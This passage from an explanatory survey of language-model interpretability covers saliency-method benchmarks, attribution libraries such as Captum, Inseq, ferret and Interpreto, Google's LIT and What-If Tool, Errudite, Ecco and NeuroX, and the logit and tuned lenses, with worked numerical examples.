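| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

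These sentences average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would put a single planted token first about 5% of the time. All the methods beat that, but the best one for BERT is the worst for the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, so a method that works on one kind of model may not work on another. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its output to a running total.

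Integrated gradients resisted manipulation well, but on BERT with a zero baseline it surprisingly did no better than gradient times input, even with 1,000 steps instead of 100. Resisting manipulation is evidently separate from finding the right word in an unmanipulated model. AllenNLP Interpret's integrated gradients also start from a zero baseline. The strong BERT results in the table's first row are for the L2 norm, and may not apply to the toolkit's vanilla gradient. The toolkit's paper describes that norm, but Wang and colleagues give the formula as the absolute dot product of gradient and embedding, which is closer to gradient times input.

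Planted shortcuts are much cleaner than natural ones because the token always determines the label and has no other meaning that could affect how the model represents it. A rating such as "3 out of 10" consists of several familiar words, and the rest of the review also bears on the label. Some natural shortcuts aren't words at all, such as a tendency to judge that one sentence follows from another because they share vocabulary. Since planted tokens should be easy to find, missing one is good evidence against a method, but finding one is weaker evidence that the method would find a subtler cue. The experiments also covered only English tasks with two labels, with a single training run per model.

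### Scores as hypotheses

Saliency maps could still be useful as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test separately. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on a naturally occurring shortcut. The team included Jain and Wallace, whose paper had started the dispute over attention, and Singh from AllenNLP Interpret.

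Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 IMDb reviews that contain a numerical rating and first confirmed that a BERT classifier used the ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and reversing it (for example, from 1 to 9) changed 34%. They then checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This was true for 64% of reviews when tokens were scored with plain gradients and 78% with integrated gradients, compared with 1.7% for random scores. According to Bastings and colleagues, the team averaged the gradient coordinates, which works poorly with BERT, so the ratings might have been found more often with better settings.

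A developer browsing these maps would probably have noticed the ratings. But the rating appeared near the top far more often than reversing it changed the prediction, so measuring its effect required the edits. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also report previously undocumented cues, including punctuation in a hate-speech dataset.

Saliency maps fail to reveal when a model relies on words shared between two sentences. A model may infer from "The banker is in a tall building" that "the banker is tall" because every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. A perfect saliency map would highlight all of these words, which tells the developer very little. To find this shortcut, Pezeshkpour and colleagues had to look for influential training examples and highlight words in them.

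They also knew what to look for in the film reviews, and every test review contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case where the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted cues in images, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands. Saliency maps revealed a visible tag if the user knew about it and examined tagged images. Without that knowledge, none of the methods reliably exposed the problem, and some maps pointed to a cue the model did not use.

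In a study with 200 participants, people who weren't warned about possible cues couldn't detect a faulty dog-breed classifier with any of the explanations, including SmoothGrad. Among those who were warned, only a method based on user-defined concepts helped. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) assesses some explanation methods more favourably, but *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize sheep by a coloured patch and mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A better scoring formula wouldn't enable a saliency map of such an image to highlight the missing patch.

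These studies used images, and a suspicious word may be easier to notice than a blurred background. Still, the defence that these methods suggest hypotheses works only if the cue appears in the text being examined and someone runs the follow-up test. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) includes that test. It uses attribution scores to choose which words to change, changes them in ways that should preserve the correct answer, and records whether the prediction changes. The failures it found include relying too much on names and topical keywords.

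### Captum, Inseq and ferret

The libraries that followed made it easier to run several methods on one model, and some added ways to evaluate the results. Facebook AI built Captum, the most general of these libraries, for PyTorch models of any kind, including those for images, audio and video (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, *Captum*, 2020). Captum's *attribution algorithms* page lists methods that score input features, the neurons of a chosen layer, or the effect of each input feature on one neuron.

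Captum also has two evaluation measures. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change when the input is perturbed. Max-sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, the kind of instability that Feng and colleagues had seen with "advertisement". *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes the functions for explaining generated text that version 0.7 added.

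*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) is a library that applies many of Captum's methods to text generation. Because a generator makes a separate prediction for every output token, Inseq produces a grid of scores instead of one score per input token. The grid can also include scores for the output tokens generated so far. Inseq can also explain why a model chose one output over another, such as "nurse" rather than "doctor", which AllenNLP Interpret's map for "nurse" did not show.

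In one example from Sarti and colleagues, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch and wrote "zijn" (his) for "her". "Teacher" scored only 0.03, while "leraar", the masculine Dutch noun the model had just produced, scored 0.13. This suggests that the model's own choice of noun contributed to the error. When they replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the correct pronoun "haar" became more likely. This replacement properly tested the hypothesis, but only on one sentence.

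They also had a model translate Turkish sentences about 49 occupations, whose pronoun can mean "he" or "she". The model chose "she" only five times. Occupations with a more unequal gender balance in US labour statistics tended to get higher gradient scores (τ = 0.25), but the correlation for integrated gradients was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. A researcher using only integrated gradients might have concluded that the occupation had little to do with the bias.

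ferret addresses this problem of choosing a method. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, combined plain and integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP in a library for Hugging Face classifiers. SHAP credits each word with its average effect when added to different subsets of the other words. For every explanation, ferret computes comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the correlation with the effect of deleting each word separately. Three further measures compare the highlighted words with those that human annotators chose.

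In "Great movie for a great nap!", SHAP gives most of the credit for a positive prediction to the two uses of "great". Its comprehensiveness is 0.41 and its sufficiency 0.09, both the best of any method. But integrated gradients multiplied by the input agree better with single-word deletions (τ of 0.52 against 0.43), despite having the worst possible sufficiency, 1.00. The measures can thus disagree about which method is best, even on one short sentence. (Attanasio and colleagues write that the model labelled the sentence negative, but their printed output gives positive a probability of 92%.)

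SHAP also performed best on ten hate-speech examples. The sample is small, and the measures favor SHAP because they test its scores by removing words, which is also how SHAP calculates them.

### Interpreto

Interpreto, released in December 2025, covers both classification and generation. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 15 model architectures, from BERT to recent large language models. The library has ten scoring methods and two measures of faithfulness, Insertion and Deletion, which add or remove words in order of importance and track how the prediction changes.

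| Library | Models | Scoring methods | Built-in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum (current documentation) | Most PyTorch models, for text, images and other inputs | Gradient and perturbation methods for inputs, layers and neurons | Infidelity, max-sensitivity |
| Inseq (version 0.4.0, 2023) | Hugging Face models that generate text | Gradient and perturbation methods, attention weights | None |
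| ferret (2022 paper) | Hugging Face text classifiers | Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP | Three measures of faithfulness, three of agreement with annotators |
| Interpreto (2025 paper) | Hugging Face classifiers and text generators | Four perturbation and six gradient methods | Insertion, Deletion |

Attanasio and colleagues list Captum as having no evaluation functions, but Captum's documentation and 2020 paper both describe them. The built-in measures perturb the input or compare the scores with human choices, so they have the weaknesses of those tests. None uses a known answer, such as a planted token. Research on newer models also relies on such tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, but it measured faithfulness by perturbing the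 input.

Default settings also matter. Interpreto multiplies gradients by the input unless the user turns this off. With BERT, Bastings and colleagues got poor results when they summed that product over the coordinates, but Atanasova and colleagues got some of their best results when they took its L2 norm. It is worth checking which of these a library computes before relying on its maps.

Interpreto's other half finds "concepts", which are recurring patterns in a model's activations. It collects activations from a chosen layer over many texts and breaks them down into these patterns. It can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few of many possible patterns. Another language model can then label each pattern based on the texts where it is strong, and Interpreto uses gradients to estimate how much the pattern affects the output.

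Poché and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which concepts help a developer whose emotion classifier makes errors even though its saliency maps look plausible. The concepts suggest that the model confuses "fear" with "sadness", and the developer discovers that two data sources numbered the labels differently. In a run on 100 news stories, the first ten concept labels included "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity Names" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which are hard to tell apart. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that when a concept makes no sense, users can't tell whether the model, the pattern or the label is at fault.

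Scoring concepts instead of words also leaves open whether importance scores reflect what affects a model's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effect of strengthening or weakening each feature inside the model. For a linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and about −0.05 with its direction, so they gave some indication of which features mattered but not of which way those features pushed the output.

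## The Language Interpretability Tool: testing a model on whole datasets

A saliency map can suggest why a model made a prediction, but to check this, a researcher has to edit the text, rerun the model and look for the same behaviour in other texts. In 2020, each of these steps usually needed separate software. Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) combined them in one interface. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) presented it in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, a system demonstration paper at EMNLP. The team included Jasmijn Bastings, who also took part in the dispute over attention, and Sebastian Gehrmann, who also worked on exBERT.

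LIT runs in a browser. The user loads one or more models and a dataset, and the page shows panels called modules. Some modules explain a single prediction with saliency maps, attention weights or class probabilities. Others describe the whole dataset with a searchable table, a map of the model's embeddings, accuracy scores, and a confusion matrix, which counts each combination of predicted and correct label. LIT can also generate counterfactual inputs by swapping words, translating a text into another language and back, or running HotFlip.

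A selection in one module carries over to the rest, as described in the *UI Guide* from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group. For example, clicking a cell of the confusion matrix can select every negative review that the model labelled positive. The user can then step through these reviews, look at a saliency map for each, and edit one to see whether the prediction changes. The user can also save the selection as a named "slice" and compare the model's accuracy on different slices.

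### The What-If Tool and Errudite

LIT grew out of an earlier Google program. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates that program mainly on tables of data. Its running example is a neural network that predicts from census records whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person, raising the capital gains entry from $3,411 to $20,000 lifted the score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991. A user might conclude that larger capital gains always raise the score.

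But the What-If Tool also finds the most similar person with the opposite prediction, and that person had no capital gains. The tool measures similarity by adding up the differences between two people across the table's columns. For numbers, it divides the difference by the column's standard deviation. For categories, it counts a match as 0 and a mismatch as the probability that two random people share a value. A plot of the score against capital gains resolved the puzzle by showing that the network gave small gains a lower score than either zero or large gains.

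The What-If Tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with almost any model but can't show gradients or attention. Sentences also don't come with ready-made columns to compare or edit. In *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, Wexler and Tenney (2020) say they built a new tool to meet the special demands of language models.

The other close forerunner was *Errudite*, a tool for text (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019). Wu and colleagues surveyed ten papers that analysed a model's errors by hand and found that each examined only 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Errudite instead lets researchers define a group of examples with a query and apply that query to the whole dataset.

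Wu and colleagues' main example is a reading-comprehension model that seems to be distracted by names. Asked who created a 2005 theme tune, it picks the person who arranged an earlier version. A query found 192 errors in which the model chose the wrong entity of the right kind, such as the wrong person. This weakness looks less serious when correct answers are included. The model gave exactly the right answer to 80% of questions about entities, and to 79% when the passage contained another entity of the same kind. The comparison isn't clean, because the 80% includes the questions with distractors. They also report 88% accuracy when the model chose the right kind of entity, but this figure is less informative because every correct answer is of the right kind, so the condition removes only errors.

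They then replaced the wrong answer with "#" in all 192 passages. The model switched to the correct answer in 91 cases and to another wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it still chose the same place in the text, including the "#". Distractors therefore seem to explain about half of these errors, although the "#" could also affect the model in other ways.

Errudite's queries also make definitions explicit. When ten people experienced with such models tried to reproduce a published error category, "imprecise answer boundaries", their versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors.

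LIT supports more tasks and kinds of analysis than Errudite, but its search is simpler. The data table accepts text, character patterns and numerical ranges. To select passages that mention a second person, a user would normally have to label them beforehand. Users can also select examples by drawing a loop around points on the embedding map. This is a quick way to explore, but another researcher can't reuse the loop on a different dataset as they could an Errudite query.

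### How LIT chooses its modules

AllenNLP Interpret relied on the common format of AllenNLP models. LIT accepts any model that a developer can wrap in a Python class, including one running on a remote server, so the developer must describe what the model's inputs and outputs mean. This description is called a "spec", and it lists named fields with a type for each.

Tenney and colleagues illustrate the system with textual entailment. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The specs look like this:

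```text
Dataset
  premise:     TextSegment()
  hypothesis:  TextSegment()
  label:       MulticlassLabel(vocab=...)

Model input
  premise:     TextSegment()
  hypothesis:  TextSegment()

Model output
  probas:      MulticlassPreds(vocab=..., parent="label")
```

Here `vocab` lists the possible labels in order: entailment, neutral, contradiction. Suppose the premise is "A woman is playing the violin", the hypothesis is "A woman is making music", and the model returns the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The component that computes accuracy looks for a field of type `MulticlassPreds` and finds `probas`. The first probability is the largest, so the component takes the first entry in `vocab`, "entailment", as the model's prediction. It then compares this prediction with the correct answer in `label`, the field that the `parent` setting points to.

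The same component can score models for tasks other than entailment, such as a sentiment classifier with the labels "positive" and "negative", so a developer who invents a new metric doesn't have to write a version for every model. The dataset can also contain fields that the model doesn't use as input. In the paper's full example, each sentence pair has a genre, and LIT can show accuracy separately for each genre.

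The interface reads the same specs to decide which modules to display. If the model returns embeddings, the embedding map appears. PAIR's *Components and Features* lists what a text classifier has to provide for each type of explanation:

| Explanation | What the model has to provide |
|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions only |
| Length of the gradient | Tokens and a gradient for each |
| Gradient times input | The above, plus the input embeddings |
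| Integrated gradients | The above, plus a way to run the model on altered embeddings |
| Attention view | Tokens and the attention weights of each layer |

The spec describes these numbers but can't guarantee they are right. LIT leaves the developer to calculate the gradients and choose which output to differentiate. If the code takes the gradient at the wrong layer, as AllenNLP's did for some models until November 2020, the array can still have the expected shape and LIT will draw a normal-looking map.

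### Negation, pronouns and a cricket captain

In their first case study, Tenney and colleagues tested how well a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. They searched a standard set of film-review sentences for the word "not" and found 56, all of which the classifier labeled correctly.

A classifier that labels all 56 sentences correctly could still get about 5% of similar ones wrong. A perfect score also doesn't show that the classifier uses "not", because a negative review often contains other negative words. Tenney and colleagues therefore looked at one review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the classifier correctly labelled negative. Saliency maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". When they deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they changed "ultimate" to "worst", it became mildly positive, as a reader would expect of "not the worst".

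These edits are better evidence than the saliency map, but they cover only one sentence. LIT's word replacer could have changed "not" to, for example, "definitely" in all 56 sentences, though someone would then have had to correct their labels. The paper doesn't report such a test.

The second case study returns to gender bias. Winogender is a set of sentences that each contain a worker identified by occupation, another person and a pronoun that refers to one of them. Versions of the same sentence differ only in the pronoun. Tenney and colleagues loaded a model trained to resolve such references and selected sentences where the pronoun refers to the worker and fewer than 25% of US workers in the occupation are women. The model resolved 83% of male pronouns correctly but only 37.5% of female ones.

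The paper doesn't give the number of sentences in this slice. If equal numbers had male and female pronouns, the smallest sample that fits both percentages is 24 of each, with 20 and 9 correct. Even with so few sentences, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. It's also much stronger evidence of a general tendency than Vig's 2019 example of one doctor and one nurse. But it doesn't show which parts of the model are responsible for this behaviour.

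The third case study concerns T5, a Google model that generates text, and loosely follows the debugging steps in Seq2Seq-Vis. From a plot of quality scores for news summaries, Tenney and colleagues chose one with a middling score that contained the phrase "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". The model had given the word "by" a probability of 28.7%, which they considered high. To find out why, they searched the training data for the 25 examples whose internal vectors were most similar. These contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times.

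Tenney and colleagues concluded that the training data had given the model a strong tendency towards the faulty phrase. That is possible, but the nearest examples to a summary about a cricket captain would probably mention captains whether or not they caused the error. The counts would be more informative if compared with those for other cricket summaries that T5 got right. Retraining the model without these examples would test the conclusion directly, but it takes far more computation than a search.

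### Moving between one example and the dataset

A single example can mislead because it's unusual, and looking at the whole dataset helps with this, as it did with the distractors in Errudite. An example can also mislead because its outcome has several possible causes. Controlled edits help tell these apart, as they did with "not". LIT makes both methods easy, so a user can form a hypothesis from one sentence, test it on a slice, and then inspect the exceptions.

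The dataset can also be misleading. One engineer used the What-If Tool to compare two models that predict a medical measurement. A bug had swapped the first and last measurements in one model's data. The error scores looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the training and test sets. The engineer noticed only because that model's predictions were almost always higher than the other's. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the bug on any slice of the faulty test set.

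A user who checks many slices may also find one that looks unusually bad only by chance. If each of 20 independent slices has a 5% chance of looking that bad by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A user who finds a weakness by browsing should therefore confirm it on new examples. Slices also can't show how the model handles sarcasm if the dataset contains no sarcastic reviews, but the user can write some.

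Comparing models shows a limit of gradient maps as explanations. In one LIT screenshot, two sentiment classifiers disagree about a sentence even though their maps highlight the same words. The maps show that both models are sensitive to those words, but not why only one model classifies the sentence correctly.

### Data size and access to internals

Tenney and colleagues reported that the interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once. They recommended offline programs for larger evaluations and noted that LIT isn't directly useful for monitoring a model during training. In *[LIT v0.5 Release] Learning Interpretability Tool*, Wang (2022) later announced better performance on datasets of up to 100,000 examples.

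LIT's creators also acknowledged that it has shallower access to a model's internals than AllenNLP Interpret or Captum, because it works with any framework. Integrated gradients needs extra code (see the table above) because LIT can't change the model's embeddings itself. The built-in attention view displays attention weights but can't overwrite them. Developers can add components that do more, and TransformerLens later included a wrapper that connects its models to LIT.

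LIT makes model-specific code optional, partly in response to users. During 15 months of studies for the What-If Tool, Wexler and colleagues found that people generally disliked having to write such code, which displaying a model's internals would have required. With LIT, a developer can start with predictions alone and add gradients or attention later.

### Sequence Salience for prompts

Wang's announcement also gave LIT its present name, the Learning Interpretability Tool, because it had gained features for images and tables. PAIR's documentation now describes it as a possible replacement for the What-If Tool on tabular data. The main addition for language models, the Sequence Salience module, came in version 1.1, according to Google's *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience*. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes the module,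 which shows the parts of a prompt that influenced a chosen part of the model's response.

The user selects a word or sentence in the response. LIT then scores every earlier token by the length of its gradient or by gradient times input. A prompt may have thousands of tokens, so LIT can add up the scores within each word, sentence or paragraph. The user can then edit the prompt, generate a new response and compare the two sets of scores.

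Adding up token scores favours long segments. For example, a 20-token sentence whose tokens each score 0.02 would total 0.40, more than a one-token segment that scores 0.30. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that this can make long segments look too important. They didn't find this to be a major problem in informal use, but they didn't measure it.

The first example is a prompt that asks Google's Gemma model to recommend dishes. In one of the prompt's three worked examples, a diner who dislikes onions is mistakenly told "You have to try it" about onion soup. Gemma then tells someone who can't eat eggs that a quiche is "worth trying". The map highlights the line in the soup example that says the dish contains onions. The faulty recommendation is on the next line, so the map narrows down where to look, but the developer has to spot the mistake by reading.

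In another example, the model sets up a school mathematics problem correctly but gets the arithmetic wrong. The saliency map is spread evenly over the earlier answers. When the developer removes some calculation notes from the prompt, the map concentrates on the numbers that matter, but the model still gets the wrong answer. A more sensible-looking map therefore does not guarantee a better response. Tenney and colleagues say that most saliency methods do not causally predict a model's behaviour, and they present the scores as a guide to what to edit next.

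To get the gradients for Sequence Salience, the sample code lets a user's function intercept the embeddings and the output of every layer, much as Garcon, Anthropic's tool for working with activations, does. The function could return altered values, but here it only reads the embeddings and their gradients.

### Releases since 2024

Version 1.3, from October 2024, extended the prompt-debugging tools to Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral and made LIT easier to run on cloud services, according to the release notes on SourceForge (2024). Version 1.3.1 followed on December 20 (Google, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024). It was still the latest release about two years later, when ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* page listed 6,641 downloads in a month. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* repository still describes the project as "under active development by a small team". The documentation lists Gemma, Llama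 2, Mistral and GPT-2 as working with Sequence Salience without further setup, so users of newer designs may have to write their own wrappers.

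## Ecco: hidden states and neurons in a notebook

Like LIT, Jay Alammar's Python library Ecco combines several kinds of analysis. Alammar (2021) built it to show what happens between a model's layers, in the hidden states and feed-forward neurons that attention viewers leave out. Ecco runs in a notebook and wraps a model from Hugging Face's library. It stores the model's activations for later analysis as the model processes or generates text. At publication, Ecco supported GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. Its code repository described it as an early research release for exploring existing models, not for training them.

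Some of Ecco's features were already available in other tools. For each token that GPT-2 generates, Ecco can draw a saliency map with one score per input token. It computes the score by multiplying the gradient by the input and taking the L2 norm, as Atanasova and colleagues had recommended. When GPT-2 XL gives Shakespeare's birth year as "15" followed by "64", Ecco can draw a separate map for each of the two tokens.

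Alammar looks at feed-forward neurons because the feed-forward part often holds two-thirds of a layer's weights. If a hidden state has *d* coordinates, the attention part needs four *d* × *d* matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output, which makes 4*d*² weights. The feed-forward part usually has two *d* × 4*d* matrices, which makes 8*d*² weights.

### NeuroX

Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and MIT had built a toolkit for neurons two years earlier. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, ranks a model's neurons because there are far too many to browse. It can rank them by how much a neuron's activation varies, how closely the neuron correlates with neurons in other models, or how useful it is for predicting an outside label, such as a word's grammatical form. The user picks a neuron from the list and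 sees its activations on a text, along with the words that activate it most.

In translation models, the neurons with the closest counterparts in other models tracked sentence length and where the sentence ends. Several models could plausibly learn this independently, since they all have to stop translating at the right point.

NeuroX also let users switch a neuron off and measure how much the translations got worse, or set it to a chosen value. Dalvi and colleagues suggested using this to control the gender of words in a translation, though their two-page paper has no measurements of how well it works. NeuroX already included the kind of experiment that Vig listed that year as future work for BertViz.

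### The logit lens

Ecco's main view of hidden states uses a method called the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post. (Logits are a model's scores for each token before softmax.) The method applies the model's output step to a hidden state that has not yet reached the output:

1. Run the model on a text and take the last token's hidden state from a middle layer.
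2. Skip the remaining layers and apply the rescaling that normally follows the last one.
3. Multiply by the output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Sort the scores and read off the top words, or look up the rank of a particular word.

Repeating this for every layer gives a series of provisional predictions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the full model and the logit lens as

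$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LN}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{m=\ell}^{L} F_m(h_m)\Big] W_U, \qquad \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer ℓ, $F_m(h_m)$ is what layer *m* adds to the running total, *L* is the last layer, LN is the final rescaling and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The lens simply treats everything the remaining layers would add as zero. This can work because each layer adds to the same running total, so a middle hidden state may already resemble the final one. On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the provisional predictions approached the final prediction fairly steadily.

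Alammar tried the method on "The keys to the cabinet" with DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2 with six layers. The function `rankings_watch` shows the ranks of "is" and "are" after each layer. "Is" ranks higher after each of the first five layers, and "are" ranks higher only after the last. Alammar asks why this happens so late but does not answer the question.

The model may have worked out that the subject is plural before the last layer, even if the lens doesn't show it. Suppose hidden states have only three coordinates, and the output matrix has the vector (1, 1, 0) for "is" and (1, −1, 0) for "are". If the hidden state after five layers is (2, 0.5, 3), then, leaving out the rescaling, "is" scores 2.5 and "are" scores 1.5. The 3 in the last coordinate could be a record that the subject is plural, but the lens can't show it because both output vectors have a zero there. If the last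 layer responds to the 3 by adding (0, −1.5, 0), the scores change to 1 for "is" and 3 for "are". The model would then have identified the plural subject earlier, and the last layer would only have used that to choose the verb.

"Is" may also score higher than "are" in the early layers mainly because it is the more common word. Alammar's example has only the plural sentence, but a user could replace "keys" with "key" and compare the two sets of scores. If the gap between "is" and "are" already differs between the sentences at layer 3, the hidden state there contains some information about grammatical number, even if "is" scores higher in both.

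### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails on several models released after GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it produced no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

The lens can be biased even when its readings look sensible. Averaged over many texts, it gives some words more probability than the model's final output does, and others less. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

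They identify two likely causes. The skipped layers may add much the same vector to every hidden state, and the output step then depends on that vector being there. The layers may also encode the same information differently. The documentation of Tuned Lens, the accompanying software, explains that representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix and a learned vector for each layer:

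$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the skipped layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the hidden state to the form the output step uses. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, even when the model predicts the wrong next word. This took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens.

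On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and was much less biased. Belrose and colleagues also found the directions in the hidden states that most affect the lens and removed them from the model. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This matters because a trained lens could pick up information that the model never uses.

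In the invented example, a tuned lens could learn to subtract half of the third coordinate from the second. The hidden state after five layers would become (2, −1, 3), and "are" would lead 3 to 1, one layer earlier than with the logit lens. Both readings are valid, because the logit lens measures how far the hidden state already points towards a word, while the tuned lens measures how well a simple conversion can predict the final output from it. The answer to Alammar's question about the late switch therefore depends partly on the lens used.

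The logit lens can work better than the tuned lens for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change what the model writes. On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens led to the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so for only one. For arithmetic, the tuned lens led to a layer two away from the best one, and steering there slightly lowered the probability of the desired answer.

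The lenses also give very different results at early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tuned lens mostly returned very common tokens, while the logit lens mostly returned tokens outside the 1,000 most common. Those number in the tens of thousands, so a random pick would usually be one of them. For this reason, the paper treats the logit lens's early readings as hard to trust.

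A lens can also miss an answer that the model could still give. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word, on six models. Nadaf steered the models with vectors computed from the average difference between hidden states with and without worked examples in the prompt. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering produced correct answers even though the answer rarely or never appeared among the logit lens's top ten words at any layer. The reverse happened in only three combinations.

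Successful steering doesn't prove that the answer was already in the hidden state, because later layers could retrieve it once the vector has supplied the task. But a small nonlinear probe found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, which is better evidence that the lens missed something. Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which closed almost none of the gaps. It can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't combine coordinates, so it would fail on the invented example too. A full tuned lens, which can combine them, might do better.

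Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose another correction, the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change to a hidden state would change the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix replaces $A_\ell$. This lens can show words that the model is likely to use later, as well as the next word. But it covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

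*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small test by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens recovered the next token better than the Jacobian lens at every layer of GPT-2 small. The result isn't strong evidence about larger models, because the test fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 texts and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

### Factoring a table of neurons

DistilGPT-2 has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of its six layers, or 18,432 in total. Ecco uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to find groups of neurons that are active on the same tokens, whereas NeuroX ranks neurons. The activations form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. NMF approximates this table as the product of two much smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. GPT-2's neurons can have slightly negative activations. Ecco sets any negative activations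 to zero before the factorization, according to its documentation page *NMF*.

As an invented example, take four neurons and the text "She lost her keys":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table on the left holds the activations, with a column for each word. The last table has a row for each of two patterns, which Ecco calls factors. The upper factor is active on "She" and "her", and the lower one on "lost" and "keys". The middle table shows how strongly each neuron takes part in each factor. The first two neurons take part only in the upper factor, the third only in the lower one, and the fourth in both. Because no value is negative, the factors can't cancel each other out, which makes them easier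 to interpret.

Real activations don't divide this neatly, so the software searches for the closest fit. DistilGPT-2 produces about 1.8 million neuron activations for a text of 100 tokens. With ten factors, the user sees ten small line graphs of 100 points each and can point at one to shade the text by that factor.

Alammar applied this to the first layer's neurons, using a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One of the ten factors has high values on pronouns. Others have high values at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which suggests that some neurons respond to a token's position.

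The reader supplies these names. The user chooses how many factors to look for, and changing that number can split or merge them. The search starts from random numbers, but Ecco always uses the same ones, so repeated runs agree even if another starting point would have produced different factors. The graphs don't show whether a factor affects the model's output.

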